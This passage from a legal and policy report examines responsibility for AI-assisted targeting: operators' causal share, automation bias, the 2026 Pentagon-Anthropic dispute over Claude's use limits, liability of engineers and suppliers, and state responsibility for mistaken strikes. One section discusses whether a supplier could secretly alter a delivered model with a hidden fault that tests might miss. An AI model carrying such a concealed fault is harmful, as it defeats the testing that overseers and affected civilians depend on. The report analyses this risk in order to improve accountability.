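human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. The share is 100 per cent if the person's action does not depend on the output, and zero if the output always determines the action.

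Suppose a tool recommends an attack in half of all cases and advises against it in the other half, and the operator follows each kind of advice 95 per cent of the time. The operator then attacks in half of the cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the human share is about 29 per cent. If the operator followed the advice 99 per cent of the time, the share would be about 8 per cent.

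The measure does not show whether the person was right to depart from the advice. An operator who rejects one recommendation in twenty at random gets the same 29 per cent as one who carefully finds the errors. The two rates for appropriate reliance would distinguish between them.

The result also depends on which cases investigators include. If an officer reviews only people the tool has flagged, the tool's output is the same in every case. Knowing that output removes no uncertainty about the officer's decision, so the formula gives the officer a share of 100 per cent, even if the officer rejects only one name in twenty. To measure the tool's influence, investigators would also have to include the people it did not flag.

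### What the students did and felt

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with the help of a red or green signal. The researchers made the task harder or easier by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. The weaker signal was right 69 per cent of the time and the stronger one 87 per cent. The table compares the human share that would have produced the best results with the share they measured.

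| Student's own ability | Quality of the signal | Best human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap appeared when students with low ability had a good signal. They overrated their own ability and relied on the signal too little. They would have done better by copying it. In a second experiment, with 30 students, the measured share in this condition was 43 per cent, again far above the best share of 12 per cent.

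The students' sense of how much they had contributed matched their behaviour fairly well. They rated their contribution after using each signal, and across the six conditions in the two experiments the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. So the large gap was between the best and measured shares, not between the measured and felt ones. The ratings depended most on how good the students thought the signal was. The correlation shows only that ratings and measured shares rose and fell together, not that someone with a 46 per cent share feels 46 per cent responsible.

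In the second experiment the students also used a signal with a much lower threshold, which missed almost no defects but turned red for 65 per cent of the good items. They relied on it far less, and their share rose to 85 per cent. Relying on it less was sensible given so many false alarms, but the screen had told the students after every item whether they were right. An officer who approves target nominations rarely gets such feedback.

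### Causal share and blame

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from legal and moral responsibility, so a causal share of 8 per cent does not mean 8 per cent of the blame. They also point out that their measure is an average over many possible cases. It cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a particular strike.

More basically, a person's causal share does not determine their guilt. An officer who approves every nomination unread has a causal share of zero. If that reduced the officer's guilt, people could escape blame by being careless. Under the law, guilt depends on what the officer could and should have done. An analyst who works without any tool has a causal share of 100 per cent but may be blameless if someone has skilfully forged the evidence.

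In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) gives three conditions for moral blame. People must know the situation they are deciding in, be able to intervene, and be free to make their own decision. Those who lacked information are not to blame unless they prevented others from informing them properly. An officer who had the intelligence file and ignored it meets all three conditions, but an officer with 20 seconds to decide and no access to the intelligence may meet none of them.

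### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Douer and Meyer note that designers often keep people in a system to deal with unexpected events, even when those people cannot do so. They describe an operator alone in a room who presses a button to authorise an attack whenever a light comes on. The operator formally decides, but has no other information and no real influence.

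The evidence on whether the public blames such people is mixed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) found that people held drivers responsible for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. But *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) cites another study in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by a human, and put more of the blame on the automation and its designers.

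The same paper describes an experiment in which a drone pilot could either launch a strike that might kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching. If commanders think the same way, an analyst who rejects a nomination takes a greater personal risk than one who approves it.

Military practice fits the idea only partly. After the second Patriot shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had misunderstood the system. But nobody was disciplined for the Tornado shootdown, and no individual has publicly been held accountable for Minab. It may be that nobody is blamed at all, which is no better for victims than blaming a junior operator.

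### Duties on operators alone

Holbrook's robot told participants that the final decision was theirs, and they had full authority to refuse its advice. They were also warned that it could be wrong and reminded of what was at stake, yet most deferred to it when it disagreed with them. A state that merely orders its operators to exercise independent judgement relies on much the same safeguards. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of software for selecting job applicants, offers one possible reason for this deference: people may feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, as they do for one they share with colleagues.

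Operators still have some duties. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice when they could check it, so it is fair to expect trained officers to look at the evidence they have and report doubts. But unless developers, testers and commanders give them the information and time to check advice, a duty to check it mainly determines whom to blame afterwards.

Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that military education should include training against overreliance. They worry that officers who repeatedly defer to a tool will gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. They base this concern on Aristotle's ethics rather than on an experiment, but the cadets' survey took only about 12 minutes and could not have detected such a change.

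### From the laboratory to war

Laboratory results apply only roughly to war. Most participants were students or members of the public, nobody's life depended on their answers, and they usually worked alone. Officers have more training and can consult colleagues, which should help them catch errors. But they may be exhausted, afraid or under pressure to produce targets.

The advice in the cadet and drone experiments was wrong far more often than a working tool's should be. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that rarer errors are harder to catch, so the cadets' low error rate may understate the errors to expect in target nomination. Holbrook's figures may be too pessimistic for analysts who can return to the original intelligence. None of these percentages is a sound estimate of how many false nominations officers approve in war, but the experiments give good reason to doubt that an approval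 step catches most errors.

An army could get better evidence by testing its own analysts in an exercise. It could mix nominations known to be false with real ones, vary the workload, and measure how often the analysts follow correct advice and override wrong advice. No strike would follow, so the test would endanger nobody. If analysts caught eight in ten false nominations when they had half an hour for each but only two in ten when they had three minutes, the commander would know how many more they miss at the faster pace. The state could also publish both rates without revealing how the tool works.

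## Suppliers' duties: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and liability for targeting software

A company that sells a decision-support tool usually understands the tool's weaknesses better than the army that buys it, but the law on attacks binds the army. The company's duties therefore depend largely on its contract. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models ran inside the Maven Smart System, had a dispute over contract terms.

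### Two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the dispute and sets out many uncontested facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

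In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the company did not consider Claude safe for either use. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

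Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

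On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which he accused of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

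Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Congress had created this power in 2010 to address the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, calling Anthropic hostile and warning that it could disable or alter Claude during a war. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

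### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California it won an early injunction in March and most of its case on 27 August. The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. The court added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

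The designation under the other statute, a 2018 procurement security law, stayed in force. A week after the California ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge to that designation. In April the judges refused to suspend it, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national-security risk covered by the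 statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but they reach different conclusions about whether the government's conduct was constitutional. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the appeals ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

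On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

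### Could Anthropic change the tool?

Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence in California that it could not switch off or alter Claude during an operation. A Claude model does not change once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it, shut it down or see what users type into it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. If Anthropic could have interfered during an operation, the Pentagon would have had an excellent reason to remove Claude, because no commander can responsibly rely on a tool that a company may disable in the middle of an attack, however well it performed in tests.

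The government then fell back on a narrower argument, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. This is harder to dismiss because tests cover only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and might miss a deliberately hidden fault. However, the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

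Boulanin and Lewis include other people's conduct among the things users rely on, so a government may reasonably ask whether it can trust a supplier's staff, but it should have evidence for its answer. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Michael's case for distrust relied heavily on the company's public statements during the negotiations. The California court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more willing to leave that judgment to Hegseth, who would have to answer for the consequences if he was wrong.

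### May a supplier forbid a lawful use?

The first argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

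Anthropic's restrictions also pose a practical problem. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The Patriot crew of 2003 had one minute to decide, so a similar crew could not wait for an answer. An officer might also be unsure whether using a system counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", since flipping a switch can change the category of a weapon like Patriot.

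Company rules are also an unreliable protection for civilians, because the company can remove them. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI revised its usage policy to permit some defence work, and concludes that such guardrails are "evolving commitments subject to revision".

The case for Anthropic is that a tool can be unfit for a lawful use. The law may allow a helicopter to fly at night, but its maker can still refuse to certify it for night flying. States have not agreed on specific rules for autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" includes many uses for which nobody has shown Claude to be safe. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. A state that uses a tool for a task its maker considers too dangerous needs its own strong evidence that the maker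 is wrong.

Anthropic also did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Both cases are sound but incomplete. A supplier may refuse to sell a tool for a use it considers unsafe, and a state may refuse to buy on those terms. Both sides should agree on precise limits before the tool enters service, so that planners know which uses are ruled out and can arrange alternatives. A supplier should not have a say in individual operations. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have changed this balance, because a state that forces a company to supply a tool for a use the company has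 warned against takes on much more of the responsibility for the result.

Designating a company as a security risk goes well beyond declining to buy from it. It can also discourage the honesty that users depend on. In a brief described by the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate among the people best placed to understand the technology's potential for catastrophic misuse. If suppliers fear they will lose all their government business by voicing doubts, officers will hear about fewer weaknesses before they use a tool.

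Anthropic's restrictions were also narrower than the publicity suggested. They did not forbid using Claude to find targets for a person to approve, so they would not have prevented anything that went wrong at Minab. They existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly whether the Pentagon complied.

### When is an engineer an accomplice?

Contracts and procurement law govern a supplier's dealings with the state, but its staff could also face prosecution for helping to commit war crimes. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, considers this possibility for providers of AI targeting systems under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

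In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) imagine software that flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat and pattern of activity. Missiles destroy the building within minutes, but it turns out not to have been a weapons store. Suppose an engineer at the supplier knew the software often made this mistake.

The engineer clearly contributed to the strike. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime, including by providing the means to commit it. But the engineer can be an accomplice only if there was a crime. If the officers sincerely believed that the building was a weapons store, they probably did not commit the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read the statute's rule on intent as excluding recklessness, so even a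 finding like the UN mission's on Minab might not be enough to establish that crime at the ICC.

Now suppose the officers knew the building was a clinic and attacked it anyway. To be liable under Article 25(3)(c), the engineer must have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In a 2016 judgment about corrupted witnesses, ICC judges confirmed that knowing one's conduct will assist a crime is not enough. It would therefore be hard to convict, under this provision, an engineer who suspected the army of attacking clinics but only wanted to keep the contract. The Yugoslavia tribunal was stricter with accomplices. It required only that they knew their conduct would assist the crime and that their help had a substantial effect on it.

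Prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d), which applies to people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. They need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC used this paragraph to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, partly because he had helped to supply the weapons for an attack on a village. An engineer who learns that a unit is using the software to find and kill aid workers, and keeps improving it for that unit, would be at real risk of conviction. Knowing that one nomination in ten is wrong is very different, because an error rate does not show that anybody intends to attack civilians.

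The ICC could prosecute the engineer or an executive but not the company, because Article 25(1) gives the court jurisdiction only over human beings. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the statute, but many legal systems did not recognise corporate crime and the negotiators could not agree. If knowledge is divided among a company's employees, as it was among American officials over Minab, the court therefore cannot combine what they knew to convict the company.

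National courts have occasionally convicted suppliers. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and a colleague to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing what it was used for. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals for mustard gas. Prosecutors would find it harder to convict the supplier of a decision-support tool, because armies can use the same program lawfully every day and it may be unclear what the supplier knew about a particular misuse.

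Jurisdiction is another obstacle. The ICC can usually act only if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the accused is a national of one. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. Palestine is, so the court could in principle pursue an American engineer over crimes in Gaza, but ordinarily not over any in Minab, Iran. Its jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza may also narrow. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) warns of growing signs that member states are preparing to amend the statute to meet President Trump's demands.

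### Sharing the legal work in Britain

Only the worst suppliers can be held criminally liable. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) worry more about well-meaning companies that build something the armed forces cannot lawfully use. They argue that industry has no obligation to make its products comply with the law of armed conflict, although Britain, as a state, may deploy only systems that do.

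Companies now initiate much of Britain's military AI themselves instead of building to a government specification. The Ministry of Defence plans to spend over £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web" linking sensors and weapons, and up to £750 million through a partnership with Palantir. If lawyers find a serious problem only after a company has finished its product, the ministry must either pay for a redesign or risk breaking the law.

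Sari and Evans blame this partly on the ministry's preoccupation with ethics. Its main policy on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones, and its passages on assurance, the process of showing that a system is fit for use, do not mention the law. They want the ministry to treat legal duties separately from ethical ones, work out exactly what the law requires, set detailed expectations for companies and talk to them early in development.

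This is a sensible division of labour. A software label such as "lorry" is a factual judgement, but "lawful target" is a legal one, and a company should not have to guess what the ministry's lawyers would accept. Many rules are contested, as Sari and Evans emphasise, and a government may be reluctant to commit itself in writing. It could still give companies its working interpretation and revise it later.

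Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, see the opposite danger. They agree that it makes sense to consider humanitarian law at the design stage, but fear that states will rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". A designer can make a screen show the age of every source, but nobody can decide at the design stage whether the expected deaths from an attack next year will be excessive.

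### What a supplier owes

Suppliers can make reliance on their tools more responsible in at least four ways. The table separates what the law generally requires of them, what a contract can add, and what they owe only ethically.

| Duty | Law | Contract | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing limits | Not to deceive the buyer, since false test results can amount to fraud | To state error rates, test conditions and unsuitable uses | To volunteer weaknesses the buyer did not ask about |
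| Supporting tests | Usually nothing beyond the contract | To give testers access to the tool and to staff who can explain it | To object if the military fields the tool untested |
| Warning of known failures | No general duty under the law of war, though silence can weaken a defence in court | To report faults by a deadline, including after delivery | To warn even after the contract ends |
| Keeping logs | To preserve relevant records for legal proceedings | To record agreed events and keep them for a set time | To design the tool so that investigators can reconstruct a nomination |

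American law gives suppliers one incentive to warn the government of dangers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court protected suppliers from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

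This gives little help to people who are attacked. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to those against whom authorised force is directed. The duties that protect civilians from a faulty tool therefore depend mostly on what the state writes into the contract, which civilians have no part in negotiating.

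A supplier also needs information from the military in order to warn it. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, scores prompts for risk and records the scores, but Anthropic cannot read them. If Claude repeatedly mistranslated a dialect in intelligence reports, Anthropic would not know unless someone told it. Secrecy may justify withholding the reports, but the military could still send a description of the error or an invented example that reproduces it.

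One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned another software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The California court noted that the record did not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. A contract could prevent such misunderstandings by naming an officer to take the supplier's technical questions. It could also require the military to report serious errors within a fixed period, and forbid the supplier from replacing a model until the military has tested the new one.

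Such clauses would also make it harder for suppliers to excuse their failures. If Palantir's contract required it to show users how old the data are, for example, the company could not excuse a failure to do so by saying that the data belong to the customer. The state could then demand a correction or payment.

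## The state's liability for a mistaken AI-assisted attack

Victims of a mistaken strike usually have their best chance of legal redress in a claim against the state whose forces attacked. A supplier's contract gives them no rights, and criminal courts rarely convict anyone for an honest error.

Suppose an army is fighting a militia in a foreign city. Its decision-support tool compares radio signals with those of known militia transmitters, identifies a house as a militia command post, and recommends attacking it. An analyst and a commander believe the tool is right, and aircraft bomb the house, unintentionally killing a civilian family of six. The signals came from a taxi company's dispatcher on the ground floor.

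The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for such claims in its articles on state responsibility. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not generally require fault or damage, so whether either matters depends on the obligation.

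### Whose act was it?

Article 4 treats the conduct of every state organ as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank or function. This covers the analyst, the commander, the aircrew and the officials who bought the tool. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". If Israeli officers broke written rules by relying solely on Lavender, Israel would still be responsible for any unlawful attacks that followed.

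International law also treats the state as a single legal person. The agency that kept the outdated entry on the Minab school and the command that planned the strike both belong to the United States, so it cannot escape responsibility by blaming either one. A state can be responsible for omissions as well as actions. The International Law Commission's commentary cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody.

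An engineer at a private supplier is not normally a state organ, so the engineer's mistake counts as the state's act only in special cases, for example if the engineer was working under the state's direction or control. But the army is a state organ, so its decision to use the faulty software is an act of the state.

The attribution rules assume that a person acted. Bérénice Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that this person's conduct must also have helped to cause the breach. Operators who cannot really assess a tool's recommendations may not meet this condition. Boutin would then attribute the attack to the state through the people who decided to deploy the tool, since they could have found out its limits. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, denies that attribution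 depends on causation. The disagreement does not change the result for the bombed house, because the commander's order was a human act, however little thought went into it.

### Does an honest mistake excuse the state?

If the army skipped a feasible check, such as finding out which businesses used the address, it breached the duty to take precautions, and good faith is no defence. Lawyers disagree about whether an army breaches the rule of distinction when it does everything feasible and still bombs the wrong house.

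In an example from Pacholska, a defence system at a military base detects a group approaching in the dark with machetes. The group ignores lights and audio warnings, and sentries confirm that the group looks hostile. The commander accepts the system's suggestion and orders an attack. The people turn out to be villagers who had brought the machetes for protection while fleeing an armed group. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that the commander's state broke no rule if no other precaution was feasible. On this view, it makes no difference whether the false information came from software or from a sentry.

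Pacholska finds modest support for this position in court decisions and state practice. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Few other bodies have ruled on states' liability for violations of humanitarian law. In 2017 the English High Court described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel has called a commander's intent critical. Under New Zealand's military manual, an attack on a place honestly believed to be a military target does not become unlawful if the place proves to be civilian. The American manual calls for good-faith judgments based on the information available.

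Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne and other scholars reply that the rule's wording contains no mental element. Additional Protocol I uses "wilfully" when it defines the war crime of attacking civilians, but not when it states the basic rule, so its drafters evidently knew how to require intent. The court decisions also provide less support than they appear to, because the High Court case was about arms exports to Saudi Arabia and did not depend on this point, and the Claims Commission considered only serious violations.

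Some lawyers also cite states' practice of paying victims ex gratia, meaning without admitting liability, as evidence that states consider honest mistakes lawful. Pacholska finds this argument weak because states also make such payments for obvious violations, as the United States did after its attack on the hospital in Kunduz.

The wording favours the stricter reading, but a court today would probably follow the more lenient one, given what states say and do. The lenient reading protects a state less than it seems to, because the mistake must be reasonable as well as honest. Suppose the defence ministry's testers knew that the tool confused commercial radios with military ones, and nobody told the commander. The state's mistake would be unreasonable even though the commander's was reasonable. Pacholska's analysis concentrates on the commander's conduct, but in a claim against the state,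 a court should also consider the testers and their superiors. Their failure to warn the commander is also the state's conduct, and ignoring it would let a state improve its legal position by keeping its commanders ignorant.

A government might instead call the bad recommendation a technical failure. Article 23 excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction in a weapon usually qualifies, but warns against treating every failure of military AI this way. The excuse fits decision support badly because the commander can refuse a wrong recommendation, so it does not make sparing a house impossible. Nor does the article excuse a state that assumed the risk, as a state arguably does when its army fields a tool it knows makes errors.

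### What the state would owe

A state that has committed a breach must end it if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer guarantees that it will not happen again. Here that could mean withdrawing the radio-matching software until it is corrected. The state must also make full reparation. It can rebuild the house, but most of the reparation would have to be money. Compensation covers any financially assessable damage, including proven loss of profits, and is not a punishment. The state may also owe an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. Under Article 91, a party that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands".

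Compensation based on financial loss can undervalue lives. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ awarded Britain £700,087 for a lost destroyer but only £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and other costs resulting from sailors' deaths and injuries.

States often avoid such judgments by settling. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed faulty targeting data. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, without accepting legal liability. In 1996 Iran and the United States settled their dispute over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, before the ICJ could rule on it. Such payments can reach families sooner than a judgment would, but the state doesn't have to explain what went wrong or promise to correct it.

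The family's relatives may have no court to go to. Under the Commission's articles, whether individuals can bring a claim depends on other rules, so relatives usually rely on their own government to bring one. The ICJ can hear that government's case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

Article 48 also lets other states demand that a breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, argues that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law are obligations of this kind. Zigane also reads Article 54 as giving these states a right to act on their own, for instance by suspending arms exports or restricting access to decision-support software. This reading goes too far, because Article 54 only preserves whatever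 right states already have to take "lawful measures", and the International Law Commission described the law on countermeasures in the general interest as uncertain. A state can stop exports it had no duty to supply, but as Zigane acknowledges, alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to do even that.

### Can a state break the law before it uses the tool?

Boutin argues that a state can be responsible before a tool harms anyone. Article 1 of each Geneva Convention obliges states to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law. Boutin infers that they must build legal obligations into military AI throughout its design, training and testing, an approach called compliance-by-design. If a system cannot comply, the state must stop developing it or give people a larger role in its use. A state that buys a tool must question the seller and test the product, and may not use secrecy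 or technical complexity as an excuse.

One objection is that the law prescribes results, such as not attacking civilians, but doesn't specify how to design software. A state could buy a poor tool and still act lawfully by checking every output or never using the tool. Boutin accepts that rules such as proportionality may be impossible to turn into code.

The Commission's Article 14 strengthens the objection, because a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. Coco and Dias (2024) apply this rule in *Handle with Care* to the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and conclude that a state does not breach that duty until harm occurs. Preparations are not necessarily a breach either. In a dispute about dams on the Danube, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia's breach began when it diverted the river, not during the months of construction beforehand.

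However, some duties require a particular action, and a state can breach them without causing damage. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that requires its members to enact a uniform law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I similarly requires a legal review of new weapons, so a member state that adopts one without a review has already broken the law. Boutin's argument is therefore sound for required reviews but doubtful for bad design in general. Bad design becomes important once an attack has gone wrong. If the ministry never tested the radio tool on civilian signals, that is strong evidence that the state did not do everything feasible to protect the family.

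Coco and Dias make similar demands of states under due diligence, which they regard as a standard of conduct found in many obligations rather than a separate duty. The standard obliges a state to acquire at least the basic means of preventing harm. Under several of these obligations, a state is judged on what it should have known as well as what it knew. They argue that because AI is well known to fail in situations it was not trained for, one may reasonably assume that a state knows of this risk. An army whose tool was trained only on recordings from the countryside could not claim to be surprised by the tool's errors in a city full of taxis.

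They recommend assessing a tool throughout its life, including where its data came from, how accurately it does its task and how it behaves in unexpected circumstances. They would also have states avoid machine-learning systems whose results nobody can explain, and perhaps return to rule-based software. This seems too strict as a general rule. A well-tested tool may make fewer mistakes than a simpler one even if nobody can explain how it works, and Patriot shot down the Tornado despite having written criteria.

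### Does legal review cover decision-support tools?

A program that recommends houses to bomb is hardly a weapon, so whether Article 36 covers it depends on how broadly one reads "means or method of warfare". Boutin thinks these words arguably cover military AI that is not itself a weapon, and cites a study by Klaudia Klonowska on the review of decision-support systems. Such a broad reading is hard to limit, since maps, radios and spreadsheets also influence attacks.

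Governments have defined the scope of their weapons reviews differently, and the United States conducts its reviews under its own policy, not under the protocol. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews records that Australia included targeting devices in its definition of a weapon. A Pentagon working group proposed a narrower definition, limited to components that directly injure people or damage property. A target-nomination tool would fit the Australian definition more easily. Australia has since said that some cyber capabilities also need review. But these positions do not settle whether AI tools need review, and governments have said little about that in public.

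A sensible test for whether a tool needs review is whether its output helps determine whom or what the forces attack. A program that forecasts fuel consumption would not need review, but the radio-matching tool would. Reviewers should also examine how staff will use a tool, because the software and the procedure together most closely resemble a method of warfare. A tool might pass if analysts have an hour for each nomination and fail if they have eight seconds. According to Coco and Dias, reviewers must assess the normal or expected uses but need not foresee every possible misuse. An army that plans to process hundreds of nominations a day therefore cannot ask for a review that assumes ten.

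Developers may update a model soon after the review. Coco and Dias, following ICRC guidance, write that the duty to review extends to existing weapons, means and methods if a modification alters their functions. This test works better for a drone newly armed with a missile than for a retrained model, which may do the same job as before but make different mistakes.

Suppose a tool makes 900 nominations in a city and 100 in the surrounding villages, and 90 per cent are correct in both places. After an update, 96 per cent are correct in the city but only 60 per cent in the villages. A report that gave only the average would show an improvement, because the total number of correct nominations rises from 900 to 924, even though the share of wrong nominations in the villages rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

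A state should decide during the original review which changes will require a new review. These could include new sources of data, use in a new region, a different threshold, or a rise in errors for any large group of people or places. The list should include changes to settings that users can adjust without retraining the model, such as Lavender's threshold.

### When an ally supplies the tool or the target

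The state whose army bombed the house is responsible for its own conduct even if an ally built the radio tool or supplied the address, and it cannot hand its duty to verify the target to the ally. It may also be responsible for the conduct of an analyst on loan from the ally. Under Article 6 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of another state's organ if the organ has been placed at its disposal and is exercising the borrowing state's governmental authority.

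The ally may also be responsible. Article 16 applies to a state that helps another commit a wrongful act, if the helping state knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if that state had committed it. Boutin imagines a state that supplies AI-generated targets for its partner to verify. If the partner attacks without adequate human approval, the supplying state becomes responsible once it learns of this, for instance because mistakes recur.

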